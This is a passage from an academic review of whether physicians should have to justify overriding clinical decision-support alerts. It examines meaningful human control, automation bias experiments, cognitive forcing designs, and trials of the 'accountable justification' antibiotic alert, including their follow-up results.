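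On tracing, the Ghent paper objects that the respondents never indicated that anyone involved in the design had to understand the system's possible effects. This is an argument from silence, and the tracing condition does not require the person who understands those effects to be a designer. The paper's own summary of the condition accepts someone in the system's "design history or use context", which includes the physician. Some respondents also cared about what happened before the software reached them. In the companion paper, respondent 13 wanted a randomised trial of the software's quality, and respondent 12 wanted peer review and asked, "how else would I know their performance?"

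A better argument supports the Ghent paper's conclusion on tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that someone is in control if she cannot appreciate the real capabilities of the system she works with. If most respondents would accept an explanation that need not be correct, they would accept less understanding than tracing requires. Respondent 3 expected physicians to learn through use "what makes it go astray", which would help, but only after some time and perhaps some mistakes.

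One could also defend the respondents by arguing that having to state a reason improves control on both counts. It might make the decision more responsive to reasons, since a physician who cannot think of one may reconsider, and easier to trace, since the record would show who overruled the system and why.

The argument about responsiveness only partly succeeds. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, so we can ask how much a stated reason adds. Most of the responsiveness comes from the power to overrule. A physician who orders the antibiotic for pneumonia and withholds it for a bladder infection responds to the difference whether or not she writes down why. Writing down the reason helps if it makes her notice that the reason is weak or if someone uses the entries to correct the rule, but an entry of "other" serves neither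 purpose. Requiring a pharmacist's approval can help or harm, because the pharmacist may block a wrong override or a correct one.

A stated reason helps more obviously with tracing, but it can also mislead. It records who overrode the advice and why, while the tracing condition requires understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots, who can override a collision-avoidance system. A pilot should check beforehand that the system will allow him to do his duty, but he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he ends up unable to act properly through no fault of his own, responsibility may trace back to them. Similarly, a physician may override a sound warning because the people who set up the alerts buried it among a hundred useless ones. A log that contains only her reason will identify only her as responsible. And if she follows bad advice and the man with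 pneumonia goes without his antibiotic, a system that requires reasons only for overrides will have no record of her reason.

### Who has to justify a disagreement

A reason requirement makes physicians justify disagreeing with the system but not agreeing with it. Ethicists have debated whether the burden of justification should fall this way, mostly with machine-learned advice in mind. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) compares the main positions using an invented case. A 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. An AI system that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers close monitoring without treatment, partly because the patient is stable and has had bad experiences with these drugs.

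Some writers would have Dr Parker defer to the algorithm. According to Pozzi and colleagues, Grote and Berens argued in 2020 that deferring can seem reasonable when doctor and algorithm are equally confident, because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. In 2021 Bjerring and Busch went further, arguing that a physician who wants to believe what is most likely true should align her verdict with that of a superior system, although they worried that this would damage patient-centred medicine. They accepted that a physician's tacit knowledge, which she cannot fully put into words, may sometimes excuse her from following the advice, but they put the burden of proof on her.

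This burden is hard to meet in a reason box, because tacit knowledge is the kind a physician finds hardest to write down. If she only had to record her reasons, she could enter "clinical impression" and carry on, but if someone had to approve them, that entry might not be accepted. Pozzi and colleagues also reject the premise. They consider many claims that AI outperforms doctors inflated, and they point out that Dr Parker and the system rely on different evidence. The system can compare the patient with many similar ones, while Dr Parker can hear what this patient fears.

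Others let the clinician make the final decision, as many laws and guidelines do. Pozzi and colleagues complain that these laws and guidelines rarely specify when overruling is appropriate, so a physician might reject good advice just because they dislike algorithms. They illustrate the danger with the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England, which seriously injured five people after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They concede that similar incidents with medical AI are poorly documented.

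Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022 that a disagreement between a physician and an autonomous diagnostic system should trigger a second opinion from another physician. They argue that two physicians can exchange reasons and share responsibility as equals, which a physician and a machine cannot. The Ghent respondents said they could not find a colleague in the software, and the proposal would give them one. But it would take far more of physicians' time than a reason box, and could hardly apply to drug alerts that physicians override dozens of times a day. Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion may delay urgent treatment, and that the second physician may suggest a third treatment and leave the disagreement with the AI unresolved.

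Pozzi and colleagues think a disagreement need not have a winner. The recommendation might prompt Dr Parker to reconsider and settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither side had proposed. A form that records only "accepted" or "overridden" could not capture this outcome. They also argue that agreement between clinician and AI can be a problem, which counts against demanding reasons only from clinicians who disagree. But they leave explicit criteria for handling disagreements to future research, so Dr Parker gets little more practical guidance from them than from the guidelines they criticise.

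Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, defend the physician's professional judgement, but not a right to do as she likes. A patient may refuse treatment for a bad reason or for none, because the life is the patient's own. A physician has discretion only because general rules cannot cover every patient, and she must use it for the patient's health and wishes. If AI support demonstrably leads to better decisions for patients, she has no right to ignore it. She may depart from a particular recommendation, and sometimes must, if she has arguments that it is not the best one for this patient.

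On this account a physician always owes a reason for departing from good advice, which fits respondent 2's wish better than respondent 16's "I always want to do what I want." Funer and Wiesing count the patient's characteristics, preferences and abilities as good reasons, but not financial incentives or flaws in the physician's own decision-making. By this test, Dr Parker could cite her patient's fear of bleeding. The test leaves open who should apply it, and a duty to have reasons does not by itself require physicians to file them.

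Drawing on experience outside healthcare, they also warn that a person who disagrees with an AI recommendation often needs far more and better evidence than went into producing it. Because agreeing is easier, this can discourage people from challenging the AI, especially when they are short of time. Without legal protection, a recommendation could become a "quasi-command".

How much a physician should have to justify an override therefore ought to depend on how good the advice is. In most of the results that Carli and colleagues reviewed, fewer than half of the rule-based medication alerts were clinically relevant. Where that holds, a physician who overrides an alert is more likely to be right than the alert is, so the case for making her explain has to rest on the harm that wrong overrides do. Requiring reasons is easier to defend when a machine-learned system has proved more accurate than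 physicians on similar patients. Even then, a physician who sees only the system's estimate would have to justify rejecting it without being given any reasons for it.

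## How having to give a reason changes a decision

A duty to give reasons could be fair to physicians without improving their decisions. Its effect depends on how it works, and the clearest design to examine comes from US primary care, where researchers built an alert called "accountable justification" to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for colds, bronchitis and flu, which are mostly viral. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the alert in a plan for a trial at 49 clinics in Massachusetts and southern California.

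They doubted that more teaching would help. Education, feedback and financial incentives had generally cut antibiotic prescribing by only about 10%, perhaps because most doctors already knew the guidelines. The alert was meant to appeal to doctors' self-image and their concern for what colleagues think of them.

### One antibiotic order from start to finish

The alert runs on fixed rules. Suppose a physician orders an antibiotic for a woman with a heavy cold. After the physician enters the order and the diagnosis, the software checks the patient's history for conditions that might make the guideline a poor fit. Persell, Doctor and colleagues, who piloted the alert at a Chicago clinic, give heart failure and cirrhosis as examples in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016). If the record lists such a condition, no alert appears.

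This patient has none, so the physician sees a message with a short summary of the guideline, which advises against antibiotics for this kind of infection. She can cancel the order without explaining why, and the alert then adds nothing to the record. If she still wants to prescribe, the message prompts her to tick a box and type her reason, with a warning that it will go into the patient's record, where other clinicians can see it. She can prescribe without typing a reason, but the record will then include the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given."

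The alert doesn't strictly require a reason. The physician can leave the box empty, but the record will show that she did. Nobody has to approve her entry, and the alert doesn't send it to a reviewer. A colleague might read it if the patient comes back a week later, still coughing, or nobody might ever read it.

*A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* covers three later rule-based alerts of this type, which a Chicago health system piloted in 2019. They concerned opioids, risky prescribing for older patients, and unneeded tests. Clinicians saw a warning to cancel the order, with notice that they would be asked for a reason if they continued. In the alert on risky prescribing, physicians could also add their reason to the patient's after-visit summary. Clinicians typed something in 64.2% of encounters and left the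 default sentence in the rest.

### Preset reasons and free text

Persell and colleagues deliberately offered no preset reasons. Many other systems offer a menu, which is quicker for the physician and makes the answers easy to count, but may also suggest reasons she didn't have. A physician who ordered the antibiotic out of habit can pick the first plausible item on a menu, but has to come up with her own reason when given an empty box.

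Free text has a limited advantage because physicians can enter anything in the box. In the 2019 pilots, entries averaged 28.7 characters, or roughly five words. A menu, by contrast, may leave out the physician's real reason.

The two formats can also be combined. *A Qualitative Description* suggests that the warning could list common but inappropriate reasons and flag them as poor grounds for going ahead. A physician about to type one of those reasons would then see the objection first, and might reconsider or might just learn to avoid that wording.

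### Three ways it could work

Asking for a reason could change what a physician does in at least three ways:

- **A pause.** She has to stop, and while she looks for a reason she may notice that she hasn't got a good one. *A Qualitative Description* compares the prompt to a speed bump.
- **Answerability.** She knows that colleagues may see her reason and doesn't want to look careless or ignorant.
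- **Effort.** Cancelling takes less work than explaining, so she cancels.

The pause and answerability are supposed to make the clinician think about the patient, but the effort of giving a reason can change her order even if she doesn't. Persell and colleagues counted on effort as well as reputation. Their alert makes not prescribing the default, and they expected people to stay with a default partly because it is easier and partly because people regret harm from acting more than harm from failing to act.

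The three explanations lead to different expectations about how the requirement should perform:

| | If nobody reads the reasons | If one click on a menu is enough | After months of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | It still works, since the thinking comes before any reading | It works less well, since the menu supplies the reason | It fades as physicians learn to answer automatically |
| Answerability | It works until physicians find out | It works less well, since a menu choice tells colleagues little | It lasts if colleagues react to the reasons and fades if they never do |
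| Effort | It works equally well | It nearly disappears | It lasts unless physicians find a shortcut |

If requiring a reason reduces overrides even when nobody reads the reasons, it could be because physicians pause to reconsider or because they want to avoid the effort of writing one. Telling these apart would require looking at which overrides disappear. Physicians who reconsider should mostly drop overrides they can't defend, while those avoiding the effort may also drop correct ones, especially at the end of a long clinic.

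Effort should matter less for the antibiotic alert than it would if physicians had to enter a reason, because leaving the alert's box empty takes almost no time. A physician who knows this and still cancels the antibiotic order probably minds how the default sentence would make her look.

Another, simpler explanation is that physicians change their decisions because of the guideline summary. It reminds the physician of a rule and shows that the profession disapproves of what she is about to do, as an ordinary reminder could. To isolate the effect of asking for a reason, researchers would have to compare the alert with the same message without the box for a reason. In their plan, Persell and colleagues assigned clinics to every combination of the alert, a list of alternative treatments and emails comparing doctors with the lowest prescribers, but no clinic received the guideline message alone.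 All the doctors were asked to complete a short course on the guidelines beforehand, so the summary is less likely to have taught them anything new, but they could still have needed reminding.

### Thinking harder for an audience

Psychologists have found that having to justify one's views improves thinking only under some conditions. One of them, Philip Tetlock, reports that people often criticise their own views in advance if they learn, before seeing the evidence, that they will have to justify those views to an audience whose opinions they don't know. If they know what the audience thinks, they can skip this self-criticism and adopt its view, a shortcut called the acceptability heuristic.

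Tetlock and Jennifer Lerner reviewed this research in 1999. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) summarises their review as finding that the benefits were usually greatest when people learned before deciding that they would answer to an unknown audience. In a follow-up, Lerner and Tetlock (2003) proposed a framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017), "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." He added that for accountability to help, people must respect the audience and must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

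The antibiotic alert fits these conditions badly the first time a physician sees it. She has already ordered the drug and may have told the patient to expect it, so she has to defend a decision she has already made. She can also tell from the message what her colleagues are supposed to think. The easiest way to avoid criticism is to cancel the order, whether or not she has thought again about the patient. Cancelling is usually right for a cold, but the same pressure would push a physician towards wrongly accepting the advice in the case of the man with *Pneumocystis* pneumonia.

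Once she has seen the alert a few times, she knows before deciding on treatment that ordering an antibiotic for a cold will bring up the question. *A Qualitative Description* similarly suggests that a prompt may be unlikely to change the current order but could influence orders for later patients. If so, much of the effect would come from orders that physicians never place. Measuring prescriptions per visit, as Persell and colleagues planned to do, would capture this effect, which a count of orders canceled after an alert would miss.

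Who reads the reasons also matters. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) discusses intelligence analysts, who might answer to a colleague or a superior, to someone with known or unknown views, or to someone collaborative or adversarial. Hospitals face similar choices. A physician who needs a pharmacist's approval for a drug pair can guess his concerns and may write whatever is most likely to satisfy him. If she doesn't know who will review her entry the next day, she has more reason to consider objections from several sides. By Tetlock's account, later review could therefore improve her thinking more than prior approval, even though approval gives the hospital more control over the order.

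### Accountability and automated advice

Most of that research studied people answering to other people, without machines. A smaller group of experiments studied people using automated aids, starting with how readily they follow bad advice. In *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students perform a simplified flight simulation, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. She told these students that their gauges were always accurate but that the aid sometimes made mistakes. Six of the aid's recommendations contradicted the other instruments. These students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and only one student followed none.

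The students followed the aid even though they thought it was sometimes wrong. They estimated that its directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. The aid also helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

None of these students had to answer for their choices. Wilkins writes that a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that accountable people followed wrong advice less often and missed fewer of the events that the aid had failed to report. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students looked for targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared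 among students whom the researchers had made accountable.

Professionals may react differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots trained on highly automated cockpits and found that holding them accountable did not significantly change their performance. In a later analysis, pilots who said they felt accountable did better, whether or not the experiment had held them accountable, but they may have been more careful people. Pilots already answer for the safety of the aircraft, so an experimenter's request may add little. The same could be true of physicians who already feel responsible for their patients.

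Wilkins tested accountability without an authority figure in the room, which is closer to the situation of a physician alone with a screen. He told half of 40 participants that he would interview them after a simulation game, and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed on three of 11 measures, and all three concerned how they played. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they said they were to justify their decisions. Because the instructions differed on both the interview and data collection, the players may have responded to the thought that someone was recording the game rather than to the coming interview.

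Being observed may also have affected prescribing in the antibiotic pilot. Persell and colleagues found no significant effect of the alert, but prescribing fell sharply in all groups, and they suspected this was because doctors knew they were in a study.

The accountable students in the favourable experiments had to be ready to answer for following bad advice as well as for ignoring good advice, so they had a reason to check the instruments. A physician under a reason requirement has to explain only when she overrides the AI, so these experiments don't support such a requirement. If Skitka had asked her students for a written explanation only when they disobeyed the aid, they might have followed its wrong directives even more often.

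Having to answer to others can also change what people emphasise. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress what was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to, rather than the most accurate information. Physicians who write their reasons for colleagues are similarly tempted to give the one that sounds best.

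### Making people stop and think

Researchers have studied the pause through interfaces that make people think before they accept a machine's advice. Designers call these features cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an early experiment with AI advice, showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower in them. Participants had help from a simulated AI, scripted to identify the right ingredient 75% of the time. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online.

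Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. The table shows how they did at identifying the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
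| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions made people pause, and as a result they followed the AI's wrong advice less often. They still did much worse on the questions where the AI was wrong than people without any AI. Across all the questions, the forcing functions made no significant difference to accuracy.

This experiment is hard to apply to the reason box because none of its designs asked people to justify their choices. The designs also slowed people down before they could accept advice, while a reason requirement slows a physician down only when she is about to reject it. The closest design had people choose before seeing the suggestion, much as a physician has usually chosen a drug before an alert appears, but they could keep their original choice without explaining it. The experiment therefore gives some support for having people form their own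 view first, but very little for making them defend it afterwards.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the forcing functions helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking. If the same holds for reason requirements, the physicians whom Ghent's respondent 20 called "cowboys" may benefit least from them, since a confident prescriber who dislikes being made to reflect can enter a few words and continue without reflecting.

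*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested a subtler kind of friction. It asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 others to correct spelling and grammar. Each person received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, apparently because people had to work out the rest themselves. This gives some support to having physicians write their reasons in free text rather than pick them from a menu. But it is only an analogy, and the participants were judging a suggestion, whereas a physician asked for a reason is usually defending her own choice.

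*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, a 2025 workshop paper by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes a study closer to medicine. Medical students and clinicians diagnose ten cases with simulated AI advice. They get a single recommendation for each of the first five cases and two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument, for each of the last five. Their questionnaire answers include whether they are prepared to defend their decisions to an outside reviewer. This design makes people weigh reasons whichever diagnosis they choose, so the burden doesn't fall only on those who disagree. The researchers were still collecting data when they published the paper. Because everyone sees the cases in this order, any improvement in the later ones could come from practice.

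### Whether the effect wears off

These experiments were short. Participants in the meal study answered 26 questions in about 15 minutes, and Skitka's flights took just over an hour. A physician who had to explain every override of a drug alert could write 26 reasons in one busy day. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, so these experiments can't show whether physicians would still think about their reasons after a month.

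Physicians may also learn to avoid being asked for a reason. Alerts of this kind don't appear if the record contains certain diagnoses, and *A Qualitative Description* suggests that clinicians may learn to enter those diagnoses first. A true diagnosis would help the next clinician by making the record more complete, but a false one would put an error in the patient's history. Persell and colleagues looked for a similar shift towards diagnoses that justify antibiotics in the antibiotic pilot and found no sign of it.

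For the larger trial, the researchers planned to run the alert for 18 months and then follow prescribing for a year after switching it off. The follow-up year can help separate the mechanisms. If physicians had cancelled prescriptions only to avoid typing, prescribing should rise again as soon as the box disappears, but if the alert had got them into the habit of asking whether a patient with a cold needs an antibiotic, some of the reduction should remain.

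## Trials of reason requirements

The most favourable figure for reason requirements comes from a comparison between trials. Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, analysed 162 randomised trials that compared care with and without a decision support system. The odds of success were 11.23 times as high for systems that required clinicians to give a reason for overriding advice as for systems that did not (95% confidence interval 1.98 to 63.72). The next strongest feature, evaluation by the system's own developers, had an odds ratio of 4.35.

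The search for trials ended in January 2010, and the systems the team describes are mostly reminders and treatment protocols, so the finding concerns fixed rules.

### Twenty-two systems that required a reason

The team used meta-regression, which treats each trial as one observation. They recorded whether each system had succeeded and which features it had. They then estimated how much the odds of success differed between systems with and without each feature. They chose in advance the six features they thought most likely to matter. They also asked the people who ran the trials to check the details, and got replies for 57% of the trials.

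Few of the systems required a reason. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason required | 20 | 2 | 91% |
| No reason required | 74 | 66 | 53% |

The unadjusted odds ratio follows from the table:

odds ratio = (20 ÷ 2) ÷ (74 ÷ 66) ≈ 8.9

Adjusting for three other features raised the odds ratio to 11.23. In the raw counts, systems that required a reason succeeded about 1.7 times as often as those that didn't. The odds ratio does not mean they were eleven times as likely to succeed.

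The estimate is imprecise because it depends on two failures. If two more of the systems had failed, leaving 18 successes instead of 20, the unadjusted odds ratio would have dropped from 8.9 to 4.0. Given the 53% success rate of the other systems, the confidence interval corresponds to success rates of roughly 69% to 99%. The team repeated the analysis with three other statistical methods, which gave estimates from 16 to 23 and one interval that extended to 705. All four intervals started at about 2, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the association.

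But the association can't show that requiring a reason caused the success. Each trial randomised who used the system, but designers had already decided whether it required reasons. Designers may require reasons only for overriding advice they are sure of, and physicians might have followed that advice after an ordinary reminder. Roshanov and colleagues could not assess leadership, institutional support or how easy each system was to use. They call their analysis observational and ask for trials that compare the same system with and without the feature.

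Roshanov and colleagues would usually have missed such a comparison even if one of the trials had contained it, because when a trial tested two versions of a system against usual care, they used only the result for the more complex version. An earlier analysis by Kawamoto and colleagues had also linked required reasons to success, but the link disappeared after adjustment for other features. Roshanov and colleagues distrust that analysis because it tested 15 features on 71 comparisons, of which only 23 were failures. They limited themselves to one feature for every ten failures. That limit guards against false findings in general, but it can't make up for having only two failures among the systems that required a reason.

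### Following advice and deciding well

A system counted as a success if it significantly improved the trial's main outcome, or at least half of the outcomes if there were several. The outcome could be something clinicians did, such as ordering a test, or something that happened to patients, and the size of the improvement didn't matter. In the reviews that supplied the trials, systems improved clinicians' care in 52–64% of studies. Of the studies that measured patient outcomes, only 15–31% found an improvement, and most of those outcomes were indirect measures of health, such as blood pressure. Success therefore usually meant that more clinicians did what the system recommended.

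A reason requirement could lead physicians to follow more recommendations without making their decisions safer, and safer decisions might not measurably reduce harm to patients. A trial can use computer logs to count how often orders match the advice. Someone has to judge whether the advice was right for each patient to determine whether the decision was safer. Showing that the requirement prevented harm means counting bleeds, infections or deaths, which are rare enough that the trial would need to be very large.

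An invented example shows how far compliance and safety can diverge. Suppose a system shows 100 drug alerts, of which 30 are relevant, and physicians follow ten of the relevant ones and override the rest of the alerts. Of their 90 overrides, 20 are wrong and 70 are correct. The hospital then starts requiring reasons, and overrides fall from 90 to 72. In a trial, measured compliance would nearly triple, from 10% to 28%.

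Whether patients benefit depends on which 18 overrides disappeared. Let *w* be the number of wrong overrides that the requirement prevents and *c* the number of correct ones:

rise in compliance = *w* + *c*

net gain in correct decisions = *w* − *c*

If physicians reconsidered and dropped only wrong overrides, they would make 18 more correct decisions. If they dropped overrides at random to save typing, about four of the 18 would be wrong and 14 correct, so they would make ten fewer correct decisions than before. The compliance figure would be the same in both cases. The net gain also counts all mistakes equally, although one prevented overdose could outweigh many needless drug changes.

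Roshanov and colleagues recognised this danger, warning that a reason requirement can frustrate physicians and "becomes dangerous when they simply accept recommendations to avoid providing reasons". They still consider it sound design to ask for a justification when clinicians override important, high-quality alerts. In the example, that would mean asking for reasons on alerts of which far more than 30% are relevant. Even a physician who dropped overrides at random would then do less damage.

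In one experiment, insistent drug alerts worked well with junior doctors. The doctors were responding to invented scenarios, so the experiment could show what they ordered but not how patients would have fared.

### Comparing systems with and without the requirement

Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018), in *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, looked for the direct comparisons that the meta-regression lacked. They included only controlled studies in which both groups had decision support and one group's version had an extra feature. The lead author of the 2013 analysis was also on this team.

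For most features they measured the effect in percentage points of adherence to recommended practice, corrected for where each group had started:

effect = (adherence with the feature − adherence without it, after) − (the same difference, before)

Suppose adherence rises from 40% to 52% in clinics whose system requires a response, and from 42% to 50% in clinics whose system does not. The first group ends two points ahead after starting two points behind, so the effect is four points.

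Very few of the review's 66 studies tested a requirement to respond to the advice. One had the data for the corrected calculation, which gave an effect of 0.1 points. Three others had no baseline figures or reported other measures. Their median effect was −2.0 points (interquartile range −2.9 to 8.0), so the middle study found a slight worsening and at least one found an improvement of eight points or more. Van de Velde and colleagues conclude, with low certainty, that the requirement may make little or no difference to adherence.

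By comparison, the median effect of showing advice automatically rather than on request was 22.2 points across three studies. In the meta-regression, automatic advice was not significantly associated with success. For both features, the results of the direct comparisons therefore differed from those of the comparison between trials.

Van de Velde and colleagues suggest two explanations. The analyses covered different studies, and the systems in a meta-regression often combine the same features, so the analysis can attribute one feature's effect to another. Two other reviews, by Lobach and colleagues and by Arditi and colleagues, linked success to requiring agreement or a reason, but they shared this second weakness.

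The direct evidence covers any required response, which could include ticking a box to confirm that the clinician had seen the advice, without giving a reason. The reviewers judged 43 of the 66 studies to be at high risk of bias, often because clinicians in the comparison group could pick up the new habits from colleagues, which would hide real effects. The reviewers excluded studies in which clinicians had to comply with the advice, so the result does not apply to hard stops. They also did not separate fixed rules from machine-learned advice, but the studies had all appeared by 2016 and probably tested rules.

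All of this evidence is about adherence. The review's main results include no patient outcomes for required responses, and nobody had judged whether the extra or missing compliance was right for the patients.

Kouri and colleagues tested whether requiring a reason for an override was associated with clinicians using the system at all. Of the 58 systems they analyzed, seven had this requirement. The odds of use were about 2.5 times as high for those seven, but the interval ran from 0.57 to 10.7, so the requirement could have reduced use or greatly increased it. Physicians who dislike giving reasons can stop opening a voluntary system, and a trial that counts only the advice they read would not detect this. Even a clear result on use would not have shown whether clinicians followed the advice.

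### Antibiotics for colds

The trials of accountable justification tested the alert that asks physicians to explain an antibiotic for a cold and records their silence if they don't. The alert was rule-based, and the researchers tried it first at one Chicago clinic. Persell and colleagues randomised 28 clinicians there to the eight possible combinations of the alert, a list of alternative treatments and monthly emails comparing each clinician with the lowest prescribers. The table shows how often they prescribed antibiotics for infections that don't call for them:

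| Clinicians | Year before | Trial year | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with no intervention | 7 of 57 visits | 5 of 136 visits | −8.6 |
| 3 with only the alert | 14 of 72 visits | 8 of 70 visits | −8.0 |
| All 14 with the alert | 22.2% | 4.7% | −17.5 |
| All 14 without the alert | 29.4% | 5.9% | −23.5 |

The top two rows compare three clinicians with four, so a few more or fewer prescriptions would reverse the result. The bottom two use the design better because half of the clinicians had the alert in some combination. After adjustment for each clinician's earlier prescribing, the odds of an antibiotic were 0.98 times as high with the alert as without it, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29, so the alert could have more than halved the odds or more than doubled them.

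Prescribing fell so much without the alert that the alert could do little to reduce it further. Ten physicians at the clinic who were not in the trial reduced their prescribing only from 35.3% to 28.6% of such visits. The clinicians in the trial knew they were in a study, had completed a course on the guidelines, and received up to $300 a month for taking part. They had also volunteered, so they may have been more willing to change anyway.

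When Persell and colleagues looked at all respiratory infections together, including sinusitis and sore throats, the odds ratio for antibiotic prescribing with the alert was 1.05, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.39. In the same visits, the odds of an antibiotic were about a quarter lower with the list of alternatives and with the comparison emails, neither of which required physicians to explain anything.

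The main trial had enough patients to detect a moderate effect. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested the same three interventions over 18 months. The trial covered 47 practices, 248 clinicians and 16,959 visits for colds, bronchitis and flu, according to a news report in The Hospitalist. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, reports that inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with the alert than without it (interval 2.9 to 9.1). That amounts to one fewer antibiotic for about every 14 visits.

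This is consistent with the pilot. The pilot's wide interval included a large benefit, and its clinicians without the alert finished the year at 5.9%, too low to fall another seven points. The main trial also assigned whole practices to the interventions, so physicians had fewer chances to hear about the alert from a colleague in the same practice.

2 Minute Medicine's *behavioral interventions reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescription*, a summary for clinicians, notes that each combination of interventions had only about four to seven practices. This is a fair concern about any single combination, but it matters less for the alert as a whole because about half of the practices had it.

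The seven-point effect came from the whole alert, including its summary of the guideline, and not from the request for a reason alone. Van de Velde and colleagues found that adding a required response to a system that already gives advice made little or no difference. Both results could be true if the reminder of the guideline produced most of the seven-point effect. The warning that colleagues would see the reason could also have made this alert more effective than the required responses in their review. The trials had no group that saw only the guideline message, so they cannot show which explanation is correct.

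The trials also measured compliance with a guideline. The researchers classed prescriptions as inappropriate based on the diagnosis and the patient's other recorded conditions, and nobody examined each patient to decide whether an antibiotic would have helped. But antibiotics do nothing for viral infections, and the pilot excluded patients with conditions that might justify an exception, so following the advice was probably the better decision for most of the remaining patients. This is the best trial evidence that an alert that prompts clinicians for reasons can make decisions safer, but it comes from a case where the advice is rarely wrong.

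Most rule-based drug alerts are less reliable, and a seven-point rise in compliance with them might do more harm than good.

To check whether withholding antibiotics caused harm in the pilot, a physician on the research team reviewed 18 return visits for bacterial infections among patients who had gone without an antibiotic. He didn't know which group each clinician belonged to. He judged that an earlier antibiotic might have been useful in eight of the cases, or about three per thousand of all the visits examined. None of the eight patients died or had a long hospital stay, and they were spread evenly across the groups. The pilot had too few cases to detect a moderate increase in harm from the alert.

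For the main trial, 2 Minute Medicine reports a modest increase in return visits in the group that had both the alert and the comparison emails. This is a weak sign of harm, because a patient may return when an infection has got worse or when a harmless cough has lasted longer than she expected. The increase also can't be attributed specifically to the alert, since those clinicians also received the emails. Fewer unnecessary antibiotics should mean fewer drug reactions and less resistance, but the reported results do not include either outcome.

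The main trial also offers little guidance on what its clinicians would do if they had to give two dozen reasons a day in response to drug alerts. Those 248 clinicians each saw an average of about 68 patients with these infections in 18 months, or fewer than four a month, and the alert appeared only if they ordered an antibiotic. A physician who has to give a reason that seldom may well think about it each time.

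### After the alert was switched off

The researchers then removed the interventions and kept watching. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, examined prescribing 12 months later. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, a news article from one of the universities involved, gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing:

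| | When the interventions ended | 12 months later | Advantage over control clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification alert | 6.1% | 10.2% | Fell from about 8 points to about 2 |
| Comparison emails | 4.8% | 6.3% | Fell from about 9 points to about 6 |
| Control clinics | About 14% | About 12% | – |

The last column is a simple subtraction and does not adjust for the clinics' baselines. Some clinics had received both interventions, so the first two rows may include some of the same clinicians. Even so, the alert lost about three-quarters of its advantage in a year, and the emails lost a little over a third.

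The Hospitalist, reporting from a medical conference, called the results durable, particularly for the interventions that used "social motivation". That description fits the emails better than the alert. The same report gives a total of 3,192 visits to 224 clinicians after the interventions ended. At the trial's earlier pace, there would have been around 11,300 visits in a full year, so the conference results may have covered only part of the year or only some of the practices.

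The rebound is evidence against the idea that the alert worked mainly by changing physicians' habits lastingly. Physicians could have been avoiding the effort of typing a justification, but they could also have been worried about their reputation, since colleagues could no longer see a missing justification after the alert ended. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* discusses the alert under interventions that change the effort an option requires, but the follow-up does not show that effort was the cause.

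The emails' effect may have lasted better than the alert's because the emails described physicians' own performance, while the alert covered only a guideline they had already studied. A doctor who has read for 18 months that she is "not a top performer" may remember it after the emails stop.

Linder and his colleagues conclude that clinics might keep the interventions permanently, because they are cheap and worked while they were running. But the effect could also fade while physicians are still using the alert, which is a separate problem from fading after the alert is removed. The seven-point figure summarises the whole trial, so it can't show whether physicians took the question less seriously by the eighteenth month than in the first.

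### A requirement close to a hard stop

The Philadelphia trial of the rule-based alert against combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole showed both the largest effect and the clearest harm. It ended early after four patients had necessary treatment delayed.

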